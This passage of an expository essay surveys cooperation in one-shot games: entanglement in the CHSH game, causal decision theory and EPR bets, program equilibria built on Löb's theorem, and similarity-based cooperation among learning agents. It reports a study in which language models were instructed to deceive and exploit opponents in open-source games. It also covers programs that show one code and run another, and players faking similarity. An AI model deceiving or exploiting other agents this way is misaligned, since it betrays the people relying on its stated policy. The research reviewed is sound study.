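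The partners can do better if they share a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated as quantum mechanics predicts. Cleve and colleagues describe a strategy in which each partner's question determines the angle at which they measure their particle. Ann measures at 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, and Ben measures at 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1. Each partner gives their own measurement result as their answer.

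The chance that the two results agree is the squared cosine of the angle between the measurements. In the first three rows that angle is 22.5°, so the answers agree about 85.4% of the time. In the fourth row it is 67.5°, so they agree about 14.6% of the time and differ about 85.4% of the time. The partners therefore win about 85.4% of rounds whatever the referee asks, which is the most quantum mechanics allows.

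The partners don't need perfect equipment. A bound in *Non-local games and communication complexity with noisy entanglement* (2026) implies that if the entanglement survives noise with probability *p*, they can win at least 0.854*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) of their rounds, which is more than 75% if *p* is above about 0.71. In another game that Cleve and colleagues describe, partners with entanglement can win every round, whereas partners without it lose at least one round in eighteen on average.

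Ann can't use her particle to send Ben a message, because each of his results is equally likely whatever she measures. But if a sponsor pays the partners $1 for each win, they earn about ten cents more per round with entanglement than without it, at the sponsor's expense.

Entanglement wouldn't help them in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating would still be dominated.

### Do the experiments refute causal decision theory?

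The CHSH game poses no problem for causal decision theorists, but Ahmed and Caulton (2014) argue in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* that some bets on entangled particles do. (EPR stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who drew attention to such correlations.) Two detectors each have three settings and show "yes" or "no". Their readings always match when they are on the same setting, but only 25% of the time when they are on different settings.

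In the main bet in Schwarz's *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, Ann first picks two different settings for the detectors. She can then bet that the readings will be the same, which pays $2 if she is right, or that they will differ, which pays $1. The first bet has an expected payoff of 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and the second 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so she should bet that they will differ.

Ahmed and Caulton argue that a causal decision theorist who thinks the correlation has no causal explanation can't use those odds. They claim she must treat the two readings as statistically independent once the settings are fixed, because neither causes the other. Independent readings can match every time on the same setting only if each reading is already certain. With three settings and two possible readings, at least two settings must then give the same reading. Ann's probabilities of a match for the three pairs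 of different settings therefore add up to at least 1, so her probability of a match must be at least one third for at least one pair. For that pair, betting on a match looks at least as good to her as betting against it.

Ahmed and Caulton find such a conflict on three of eight hypotheses about what explains the correlations, but not on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Cavalcanti had already argued in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) that causal decision theorists would bet against quantum mechanics in games like CHSH. Ahmed and Caulton reject that argument in a note to *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* because it treats both partners' choices as one agent's.

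Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017) reply in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* that these bets aren't Newcomb problems. Ann's choice of bet neither affects the readings nor gives her evidence about them, so causal and evidential decision theorists should use the same probabilities. Decades of experiments support the 25% figure. Ann gets one third from assumptions that the physicist John Bell proved incompatible with quantum mechanics in 1964, and an evidential decision theorist who accepted them would bet just as badly. Koberinski and colleagues add that causal decision theory concerns dependencies in nature, and that a lawlike correlation is such a dependency even if it isn't causal.

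Ahmed and Caulton anticipate part of this. They suggest that the chances relevant to a causal decision theorist measure causal influence in a single case, and so needn't match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's proof already allows the chances to vary from case to case. Schwarz doubts that any chance measures causal influence. Suppose both detectors were on setting 3, the experiment is over, and Ann can pay $0.90 for a bet that returns $1 if the readings match. Buying the bet doesn't make them match, but they must already have matched, so she would be silly to put the chance at one half.

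This reply seems right for most of the hypotheses. It is less convincing for one on which the particles carry instructions that are correlated, without any causal link, with the settings Ann will choose later. Her choice is then evidence about something already fixed, as one-boxing is. Koberinski and colleagues object that another theorem, due to Bell, Kochen and Specker, rules out the kind of instructions Ahmed and Caulton describe. Anyone who believes in such instructions anyway faces something close to Newcomb's problem. But Ahmed and Caulton would one-box there for essentially the same statistical reason, so their argument would not be new to a committed two-boxer.

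### What a trusted signal costs

A shared signal brings modest gains, and somebody has to supply it before play. In chicken, the mediator with three equally likely cards raises each driver's average payoff from 14/3 to 5. If he charges each driver more than a third of a point per game, they are better off choosing at random independently.

They also have to trust him to keep their instructions private. Suppose he secretly tells Ann what he has told Ben. When he has told both to swerve, she dares instead and gets 7, leaving Ben with 2. Her average rises to 16/3 (about 5.33), and Ben's falls to 11/3 (about 3.67), which is less than he would get with no mediator. Even if Ben finds out, he can't protect himself by disobeying, because Ann will dare whenever he is told to swerve, and he would rather get 2 than crash.

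Partners who share entangled particles don't need a trusted mediator during play, but someone has to prepare the particles beforehand and give one to each partner, and the partners have to agree in advance on how to use them. Players who have never been in contact, even through a third party, can't make these arrangements.

Even a free and honest mediator couldn't get Ann to give up her dollar, because Ben's act depends on his own instruction and not on whether she obeys hers. Ann would stop being tempted to keep the dollar only if Ben's act depended on what she was going to do, as it can when each player submits a program that reads the other's.

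## Programs that read each other's code

Suppose Ann and Ben play the dollar game through computer programs. Each writes a program and hands it to the experimenter, who runs each program with the other's source code as input. Each program outputs "give" or "keep", and the experimenter pays Ann and Ben accordingly. Game theorists call this a program game, and they call its Nash equilibria program equilibria.

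*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces cooperation in such games to the economist Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the idea in a 1998 book, and Moshe Tennenholtz named it program equilibrium in 2004. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), Binmore suggested in the 1980s that players modelled as computing machines could exchange their codes before a game, but he still thought it irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

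### Cooperating only with an exact copy

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all got cooperation from essentially the same program, which gives if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise keeps. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It has to refer to its own code, but programmers have standard tricks for making a program reproduce its own text.

If Ann and Ben both submit CliqueBot, both programs give and each player gets $2. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's CliqueBot keeps, and the most she can get is $0. So neither player gains by switching programs. In the original game, Ann could keep her dollar without changing what Ben did. Here she would have to submit a different program to keep it, and Ben's program would respond by keeping too. Binmore's objection to the fallacy of the twins was that Ann had no right to assume Ben would copy her mistakes. She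 doesn't need that assumption here, because Ben's CliqueBot reads her program and gives only if it is also CliqueBot.

But CliqueBot also keeps if Ann has added a comment to her copy, or if she wrote it in Python and Ben wrote his in C++. If two groups of programmers wrote slightly different CliqueBots, the programs would defect against each other for no good reason. A list of approved programs would help only with the programs someone had thought to include.

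### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A better program would look at what the other program does and ignore how it is written. Ann's program could run Ben's and copy the result, but if Ben's program did the same, each would run the other forever. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues credit to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, instead looks for a proof that the other program will give to it. It gives if it finds one and otherwise keeps its dollar. As long as FairBot's axioms prove only true statements, no program can keep its dollar while FairBot gives.

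When FairBot meets FairBot, both give. This result is less obvious, because each gives only if it can prove that the other will, but it follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

The theorem concerns systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so such a system can express statements about what a program does and about what the system itself can prove. Let □*S* mean "*S* has a proof in this system". Löb's theorem is then:

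If the system proves □*S* → *S*, then it proves *S*.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □*S* → *S* only when it can also prove *S*, even though □*S* → *S* means only that *S* is true if the system can prove it. If the system could prove □*S* → *S* for every statement, it would prove every statement, including the false ones. In the FairBots' case, □*S* → *S* follows from their code, so the system also proves *S*.

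Let *A* be "Ann's FairBot gives" and *B* be "Ben's FairBot gives".

1. Ann's program gives if there is a proof that Ben's does, so □*B* → *A*. Likewise, □*A* → *B*. The system can prove both by examining the code.
2. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of each part, so □(*A* and *B*) implies □*A* and □*B*.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "*A* and *B*".
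5. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both give.

Nothing in these steps requires the two programs to have the same code, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate too.

#### Where the proof comes from

Step 4 can seem to produce its conclusion from nothing, so it helps to see why Löb's theorem is true. Let *S* stand for "*A* and *B*". We know from step 3 that □*S* → *S*.

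1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *S*".
2. Suppose *L* has a proof. Then so does the equivalent sentence □*L* → *S*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that *L* has one, which is □*L*. Combining the two yields a proof of *S*. Hence □*L* → □*S*.
3. Since □*S* → *S*, it follows that □*L* → *S*.
4. But □*L* → *S* is equivalent to *L*, so the steps so far amount to a proof of *L*.
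5. Now that *L* has a proof, step 3 gives *S*.

The standoff seemed unavoidable because Ann's program would have to prove that Ben's program proves that hers proves, and so on without end. The sentence *L* refers to itself, so a finite proof can cover the whole chain.

#### Programs that give to everyone

FairBot also gives to CooperateBot, a program that gives to everyone, like Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it. FairBot could get $3 by keeping its dollar instead. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which gives only if it can prove that the other program will give to it and would keep its dollar against DefectBot, which always keeps. The second proof requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Otherwise PrudentBot couldn't rule out that a program like FairBot would find a bogus proof that DefectBot gives, and so give to it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself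 and with FairBot, and keeps its dollar against CooperateBot.

Defecting against CooperateBot may seem unkind, but Barasz and colleagues reply that many things in the world are CooperateBots in some suitable dilemma. They note that nobody with a cold infects friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse.

### Proofs of limited length

No one could run FairBot as described, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. The resulting program is now often called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

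If *k* is very small, no useful proof fits and DupocBot keeps its dollar. If *k* is large enough, two DupocBots both give. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The proof has to mention *k*, but only by writing out its digits, so it grows much more slowly than the limit and fits once *k* passes some threshold. For example, raising the limit from a million characters to a billion makes the number only three digits longer.

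In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly guessed that both would defect.

The obvious way to search for a proof is to try every string in alphabetical order, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This is reasonable for two DupocBots, but programmers who haven't seen the opponent must guess which proofs are likely to be useful against it.

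#### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default by cooperating unless it finds a proof, within *k* characters, that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots with a large *k* both keep their dollars, by the same Löb argument with "keep" in place of "give", even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot because it never keeps its dollar against a program that gives. Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions, which is that two companies that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal might stop cooperating once they open their files to each other.

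Critch and colleagues guessed what would happen when DupocBot meets CupodBot but couldn't prove it. In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the guess right for a proof system they specify in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. When both programs have the same limit *k*, DupocBot keeps and CupodBot gives, whatever *k* is.

Their proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping "give" and "keep" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot's. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot gives, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot keeps. If the swap also turns every valid proof into a valid proof of the same length, both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would give to a program that keeps, which it never does. So both fail, and by default DupocBot keeps and CupodBot gives.

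Critch and colleagues had seen a gap in this argument, because swapping the words in the two programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker that both use. Duclaux and colleagues close the gap with an axiom that numbers one act 0 and the other 1 without specifying which is which, so the system treats the two acts alike.

| | Ben submits DupocBot | Ben submits CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Ann submits DupocBot | Ann +$2, Ben +$2 | Ann +$3, Ben −$1 |
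| Ann submits CupodBot | Ann −$1, Ben +$3 | Ann $0, Ben $0 |

The table assumes a large *k*. Whichever of the two programs Ben submits, Ann does better with DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of an argument mechanically. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The formalisation also shows where the method gets stuck. One example is a program that cooperates with everyone except an exact CupodBot, and that looks for a proof of up to *k* characters that its opponent is one. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within *k* characters, that the other program's search fails, and nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

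### Running the other program

Proofs are hard to find if the other program is complicated, as a large neural network is. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot doesn't need them. With a small probability ε, it gives without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice.

If Ann and Ben both submit this program, Ann's may run Ben's, which may run Ann's again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The last program in the chain gives, the one that called it copies that, and so on back to the first program. With ε at 1%, the average chain is 100 runs long, and about one in 23,000 is longer than 1,000 runs. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated dilemmas that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

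If Ben submits a program that always keeps, he saves $1 but lowers the chance that Ann's program gives him $3 from 1 to ε. He therefore does better to submit a program that gives if 3(1 − ε) > 1, that is, if ε is below two thirds. This is the rule Δ·*b* > *c* again, with 1 − ε in place of Δ. The result assumes that Ben's program can't detect whether Ann's program or the experimenter is running it. If it could, Ben would submit a program that gives in the rehearsal and keeps in the real game.

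Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded version sometimes loses a dollar to a program that always keeps. With ε at 1%, this happens once in a hundred games.

#### Do the different programs cooperate with each other?

CliqueBot failed because two cooperative programmers might write different code. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that programs can cooperate even when their programmers choose different approaches, one using proofs and the other simulation.

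Suppose Ann submits DupocBot and Ben submits the ε-grounded FairBot. Ann's program gives if there is a short enough proof that Ben's gives. Ben's program gives if Ann's does, either at once or by copying her program's choice. So if there is a short enough proof that Ben's program gives, it does give, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. A similar argument works for a program that gives if it can prove that its own giving implies the other's. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally gives even to DefectBot. It can only require a proof that the other program would probably keep its dollar against DefectBot. With that change, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot still cooperates with none of them.

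### Which outcomes can programs sustain?

Rubinstein and Tennenholtz both proved a general result about program games, known as a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games. A set of average payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is *feasible*, which means that the players could produce it by each choosing an act, or a random mixture of acts, independently.
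- It is *individually rational*, which means that each player gets at least what she could secure if the others did their worst to her.

In the dollar game, Ann can guarantee herself at least $0 by keeping her dollar, and so can Ben. Any feasible pair of payoffs in which neither loses money can therefore be achieved in equilibrium. For example, suppose they both submit the same program. If the two programs are identical, Ben's copy always gives and Ann's gives with a probability of 40%. Otherwise, the program keeps the dollar. Ann averages $2.60 and Ben $0.20. Any other program Ben submits gets him at most $0.

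| How often Ann's program gives | How often Ben's program gives | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 40% | 100% | $2.60 | $0.20 |
| 100% | 40% | $0.20 | $2.60 |
| 50% | 50% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0% | 0% | $0.00 | $0.00 |

All five rows are program equilibria, and two DefectBots are enough to produce the last. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't guarantee that Ann and Ben will choose cooperation over mutual defection, or an equal split over an unequal one. If Ben can read Ann's greedy program before he writes his own, his best reply is to accept the 20 cents, so each of them has a reason to publish first.

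#### Three pirates and a lawyer

The programs in the folk theorem compare code, so they are as brittle as CliqueBot. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked whether programs that simulate each other could sustain the same outcomes.

In a three-player game, if each ε-grounded FairBot has to run the other two programs, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. When ε is below one half, that is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program decide at the start how many layers deep to simulate. It then gives the programs it simulates a shortened list of random numbers, so they stop sooner than it does. The simulations resemble earlier rounds of a repeated game, and a program can punish whoever defected first.

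If the programs all read from the same random list, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than she could secure alone, even one that requires the players to coordinate their random choices. They can't always do so if each has its own list. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difference with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless they both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

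With a shared list, the two honest programs get the same result in their simulations and hire the lawyer together, so cheating isn't profitable. With separate lists, the first pirate can submit a program that cheats three quarters of the time and does so consistently within any one simulation. Each honest program then has at most a 75% chance of catching it, independently of the other. Both hire the lawyer only 56% of the time, and the cheat averages 10.75 gold pieces, more than the 10 he would get honestly. If the honest programs retaliate by running off with the loot themselves, he still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues show that no simulation-based program can recover the whole folk theorem without shared randomness, a common signal like the one the drivers need in chicken.

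### Which outcome will they reach?

Duclaux and colleagues studied this question by having eight programs compete, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, with the same payoffs as the dollar game. The equilibria fell into three groups. In one everybody cooperates and gets $2, in another everybody defects and gets $0, and in the third the players mix programs and average $1.50. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every starting population they sampled ended up fully cooperative. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of the sampled starting populations ended up fully cooperative.

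So evolution can favor cooperation where the folk theorem doesn't determine whether players cooperate. But a population needs time to adjust, and Ann and Ben play only once. The researchers also chose the eight programs, each of which always gives or always keeps against a given opponent, so none could hold out for a split like $2.60 and $0.20.

#### Programs written by language models

In these studies, researchers wrote or selected the programs, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them. They first tested whether models could understand strategic code. The models read 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed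 comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 played each other over ten stages. At each stage, each copy saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs could read each other's code. They played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong color. The researchers gave the models one of three instructions: maximise your score, do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, or use deception where it helps. They ran each pairing ten times.

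The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, but didn't score much higher. The cooperative models lost a few points to the other two types. The programs read each other's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards, when the models were adapting to the earlier programs they had seen from their opponents. GPT-4o, which served as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

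Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate evolution. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive type, depending on where it started. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

The experiment shows that language models can write and interpret such programs, but it is weaker evidence that readable code made them cooperate. A one-shot game would have been a better test, because each prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward and punish its opponent without reading its code. The models' programs also became simpler over the stages as they moved towards variants of tit for tat.

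### Is it a free lunch?

Strictly speaking, the gain isn't a free lunch, because Ann's choice of program affects what Ben's program does. A causal decision theorist can therefore compare programs by their effects. Suppose she thinks Ben will submit FairBot with probability *f*, CooperateBot with probability *g*, and otherwise DefectBot. Her own options are then worth:

FairBot = 2*f* + 2*g* dollars

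DefectBot = 3*g* dollars

PrudentBot = 2*f* + 3*g* dollars

FairBot beats DefectBot if 2*f* > *g*, and PrudentBot is at least as good as either.

The older puzzle arises again once the programs are running. Since one FairBot's output doesn't affect the other's, causal reasoning seems to favor printing "defect" at the last second and collecting the larger prize. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* replies that this outcome is logically impossible. A program that would switch at the last second has different code, and FairBot would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

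A causal decision theorist can accept this without giving up any part of her theory, because FairBot is a short rule that Ann chose earlier and it has no decision left to make. The case is harder for her if the program is a sophisticated reasoner that weighs its options after the other program has read it. That program is in much the same position as someone facing Newcomb's predictor, and the causal decision theorist will think it should defect if it can. For that reason, she won't submit a program that reasons as she does.

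Ann gives up the freedom to change her mind. The code that Ben's program reads has to be the code that runs, or she would show him FairBot and run DefectBot. In the dollar game, the experimenter guarantees this and also supplies the money. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might manage without an enforcer. Two companies could each adopt a policy of cooperating once convinced that the other will, and inspect each other thoroughly. A signed statement predicting that both will cooperate could then be enough to make them do so. The statement would work without being a contract, but only if neither company could secretly change its policy after the inspection.

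An opponent that can read a program's code can exploit any weaknesses it finds, as PrudentBot does to CooperateBot. It can also punish the program for any feature of its code. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot. Since someone could write a troll to punish any given program, no program is best against every opponent.

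Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the arrangement. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if the exchange is unreliable, so that both players can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the dollar game, this means that both players keep their dollars.

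## Agents that see only how similar they are

Two programs may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a policy, a rule that chooses an act based on a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might notice that they come from the same code base.

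### Giving below a threshold

Suppose Ann and Ben play the dollar game and can submit only policies of the form "give if the reading is at most *t*". A policy is then just a threshold, and the natural measure of difference is the gap between the two thresholds. The measurement is noisy. Each policy sees the gap plus its own random error *Z*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

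Reading = |*t*(Ann) − *t*(Ben)| + *Z*

If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, no reading exceeds 1, and both policies always give. Now suppose Ann lowers her threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most one half. The gap becomes *x*, so:

Chance that Ann's policy gives = 1 − 2*x*

Chance that Ben's policy gives = 1 − *x*

Ann's average = 3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x* dollars

Ann's policy becomes less generous twice as fast as Ben's, because her threshold has fallen and her reading has risen. She saves 2*x* dollars in gifts but loses 3*x* dollars from Ben.

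| Ann's threshold (Ben's is 1) | Ann gives | Ben gives | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | $1.90 | $1.50 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | $1.75 | $0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | $1.50 | −$0.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | $0.00 | $0.00 |

Raising her threshold above 1 doesn't help either. Her policy would still always give, but Ben's would detect a gap and give less often. Both players choosing 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

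But the gift has to be worth at least twice what it costs. If it were worth only $1.50, Ann would save 2*x* by lowering her threshold and lose only 1.5*x*. Between exact copies, the gift only has to be worth more than it costs, because one copy can't become slightly less generous without the other doing so by the same amount.

Any other threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it. At 0.6, each gives 60% of the time and averages $1.20. If both thresholds are zero or below, neither ever gives. So the players still have to guess which threshold the other will pick, and guessing too high can cost a player money. If Ann chooses 1 and Ben chooses 0.6, she gives 60% of the time and he gives only 20%, so she averages $0 and he averages $1.60.

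#### What noise does

More noise needn't make cooperation harder. If the errors are ten times as large, the players can choose thresholds ten times as high and get the same results. The shape of the noise matters more. If errors have no upper limit, as with a bell curve, no threshold guarantees giving, so a policy that always gives must ignore its reading. Ben's best reply to such a policy is to keep his dollar. When the gift is worth exactly twice its cost and the errors follow a bell curve, each policy gives at most half the time in equilibrium.

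Noise can also benefit the player whose readings are noisier. Suppose Ben's policy occasionally gets a high reading even when Ann's is an exact copy, while Ann's policy never does. Ben's policy then occasionally keeps its dollar, and Ann does better to accept this than to make her own policy less generous.

### Why a causal reasoner wants to be similar

In the copy case, nobody observed or responded to the similarity, so a causal decision theorist took the thousand. Here Ben's policy responds to a reading of the similarity. Ann affects that reading when she chooses her policy, so she wants to resemble Ben much as a borrower wants a good credit score. Oesterheld and colleagues say they avoid the philosophical dispute by looking at the problem from the point of view of the people who submit the policies.

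The dispute returns if Ann doesn't choose a policy and someone tells her that she and Ben are 95% similar. Nothing she does now will change that figure. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that a causal decision theorist who sees the similarity score as a mere correlation will defect however high it is. They propose an equilibrium concept for people who reason otherwise, in which a player considering a switch to another strategy expects her counterpart to make the same switch with a probability equal to the score. In their prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up, this concept supports cooperation at scores above 50%, as does the rule Δ·*b* > *c*.

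The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) don't receive a similarity score. They predict similar agents from their own planned behavior, as in the copy case, but with an imperfect copy. An evidential decision theorist can cooperate in all of these settings, but a causal one needs somebody to observe the similarity and react to it.

### Which outcomes can a single number support?

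Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem like the one for programs that read code. For any individually rational outcome, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium, even if the measure takes only two values. The proof picks a pair of policies that produces the outcome and sets the measure to 0 for that pair and 1 for any other. Each policy punishes the other player when the measure is 1, so neither player gains by submitting a different policy.

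That measure has little to do with similarity. It could assign a difference of 0 to a policy that always gives paired with one that gives two thirds of the time, and a difference of 1 to two copies of the first. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore study measures that meet more natural conditions. The measure must treat the players alike, and no pair of policies can look more similar than a pair of copies. A player must also be able to look as different as possible from her opponent while still acting as she pleases.

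Then, in symmetric games where each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the dollar game, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This rules out unequal splits like $2.60 and 20 cents, which readable code allows. Similarity makes it easier to agree on how to share the gains, but both players can still settle on too little cooperation, as the thresholds show.

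### Training networks to cooperate with similar networks

To test whether learning agents could reach such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues needed a one-shot dilemma in which cooperating was itself hard to learn. In their game, each player is a network that receives ten numbers and returns three. One fixed function of the inputs counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and payoffs depend on how close each network comes to the two functions. Each player scores −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. Each network also receives a noisy measure of the average distance between its outputs and the other's on a set of test inputs.

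The researchers first used ordinary training, in which the networks take turns and each improves its score against the other's current version. Across all 26 runs, the average score was −5.26, slightly worse than mutual defection, and in every run at least one player scored below −5. Training failed because a network gains by rewarding similarity only if its opponent does too. Defecting is always best against an opponent that ignores the similarity reading, and two randomly initialized networks are very unlikely to find the right response to similarity by chance.

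They then added a short preliminary stage, "cooperate against copies and defect against random", in which each network trained separately to score well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Every network learned to cooperate at low readings and to move towards defection as the reading rose. After that, the same turn-by-turn training ended in partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. The average score over all 28 was −2.77, and the two players' scores differed by about 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

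These look like real equilibria. The researchers nudged each network's parameters at random 10,000 times, and in all but one of the successful runs no nudge improved the network's score. But the networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary stage, then quickly lost some of that cooperation once each was trained to do its best against the other. The preliminary stage also teaches a network to tell copies of itself from random networks, while the risk comes from trained opponents that look fairly similar to it and defect. As a result, it may cooperate with opponents that are too different from it.

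A method called LOLA, in which each network takes into account how its opponent will learn, sometimes found cooperation without the preliminary stage, but much less reliably. Only two of 128 combinations of settings led to cooperation that survived further turn-by-turn training in at least three of five runs. The experiments therefore show that similarity-based cooperation can withstand selfish training once it is established, but they give little reason to expect it to arise on its own.

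### Partial knowledge of the other program

A similarity reading compares the two policies. Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program a belief about which program it faces. The belief is a list of probabilities that depends on the opponent's actual program but needn't identify it.

A program runs its usual test on every opponent the belief allows for, and gives if the opponents that pass have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution. Suppose Ann submits DupocBot with α at 0.8, and its belief is 60% DupocBot, 25% CooperateBot and 15% DefectBot. The first two pass, for a total of 85%, so it gives. If Ben has submitted DefectBot, Ann loses her dollar. DupocBot could never lose it that way with full access to the code.

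To vary how much the programs knew, Duclaux and colleagues made the beliefs more or less concentrated on programs close to the true one. They tried two kinds of closeness. Programs are behaviorally close if they act alike against most opponents, and syntactically close if it takes few edits to turn one's code into the other's. The transparency level is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average:

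Transparency = 1 − (uncertainty left after the signal) / (uncertainty at the start)

With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits. A transparency of 0 means the programs learn nothing, so the players face the ordinary dilemma. A transparency of 1 means the programs learn exactly which opponent they face.

Using the same eight programs and dollar-game payoffs as in their study of full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria at steps of 0.01. These are the lowest levels at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

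| Caution α | Behavioral closeness | Syntactic closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation stayed an equilibrium at every level above these. Mutual defection was always an equilibrium too, so Duclaux and colleagues again simulated evolving populations, using the standard replicator dynamics model. At or above the threshold, every simulated population became fully cooperative. For example, with behavioral closeness and a caution of 0.8, the populations all defected at a transparency of 0.47 and all cooperated at 0.48.

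Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges with behavioral closeness, such as 0.34 to 0.37 at a caution of 0.9. In these ranges, the population cycled among four programs without settling, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of encounters.

The jumps are probably so sharp because there are only eight programs and each opponent either passes the test or fails it, so a small change in a belief matters only if it pushes the total past α. The thresholds in the table also depend on the assumption that certain short proofs don't exist. Nobody knows whether they do, and their existence determines whether DupocBot cooperates with two of the other programs. If the proofs exist, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution cooperative equilibria also appear at some scattered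 low levels of transparency. The finding that high transparency supports cooperation therefore depends less on this assumption than the finding that each level of caution has a single threshold.

### Faking similarity

Ann does best if Ben's policy gets a low reading while hers keeps the dollar. She would then have $3 and Ben would have lost $1, so rewarding similarity gives other people a reason to fake it.

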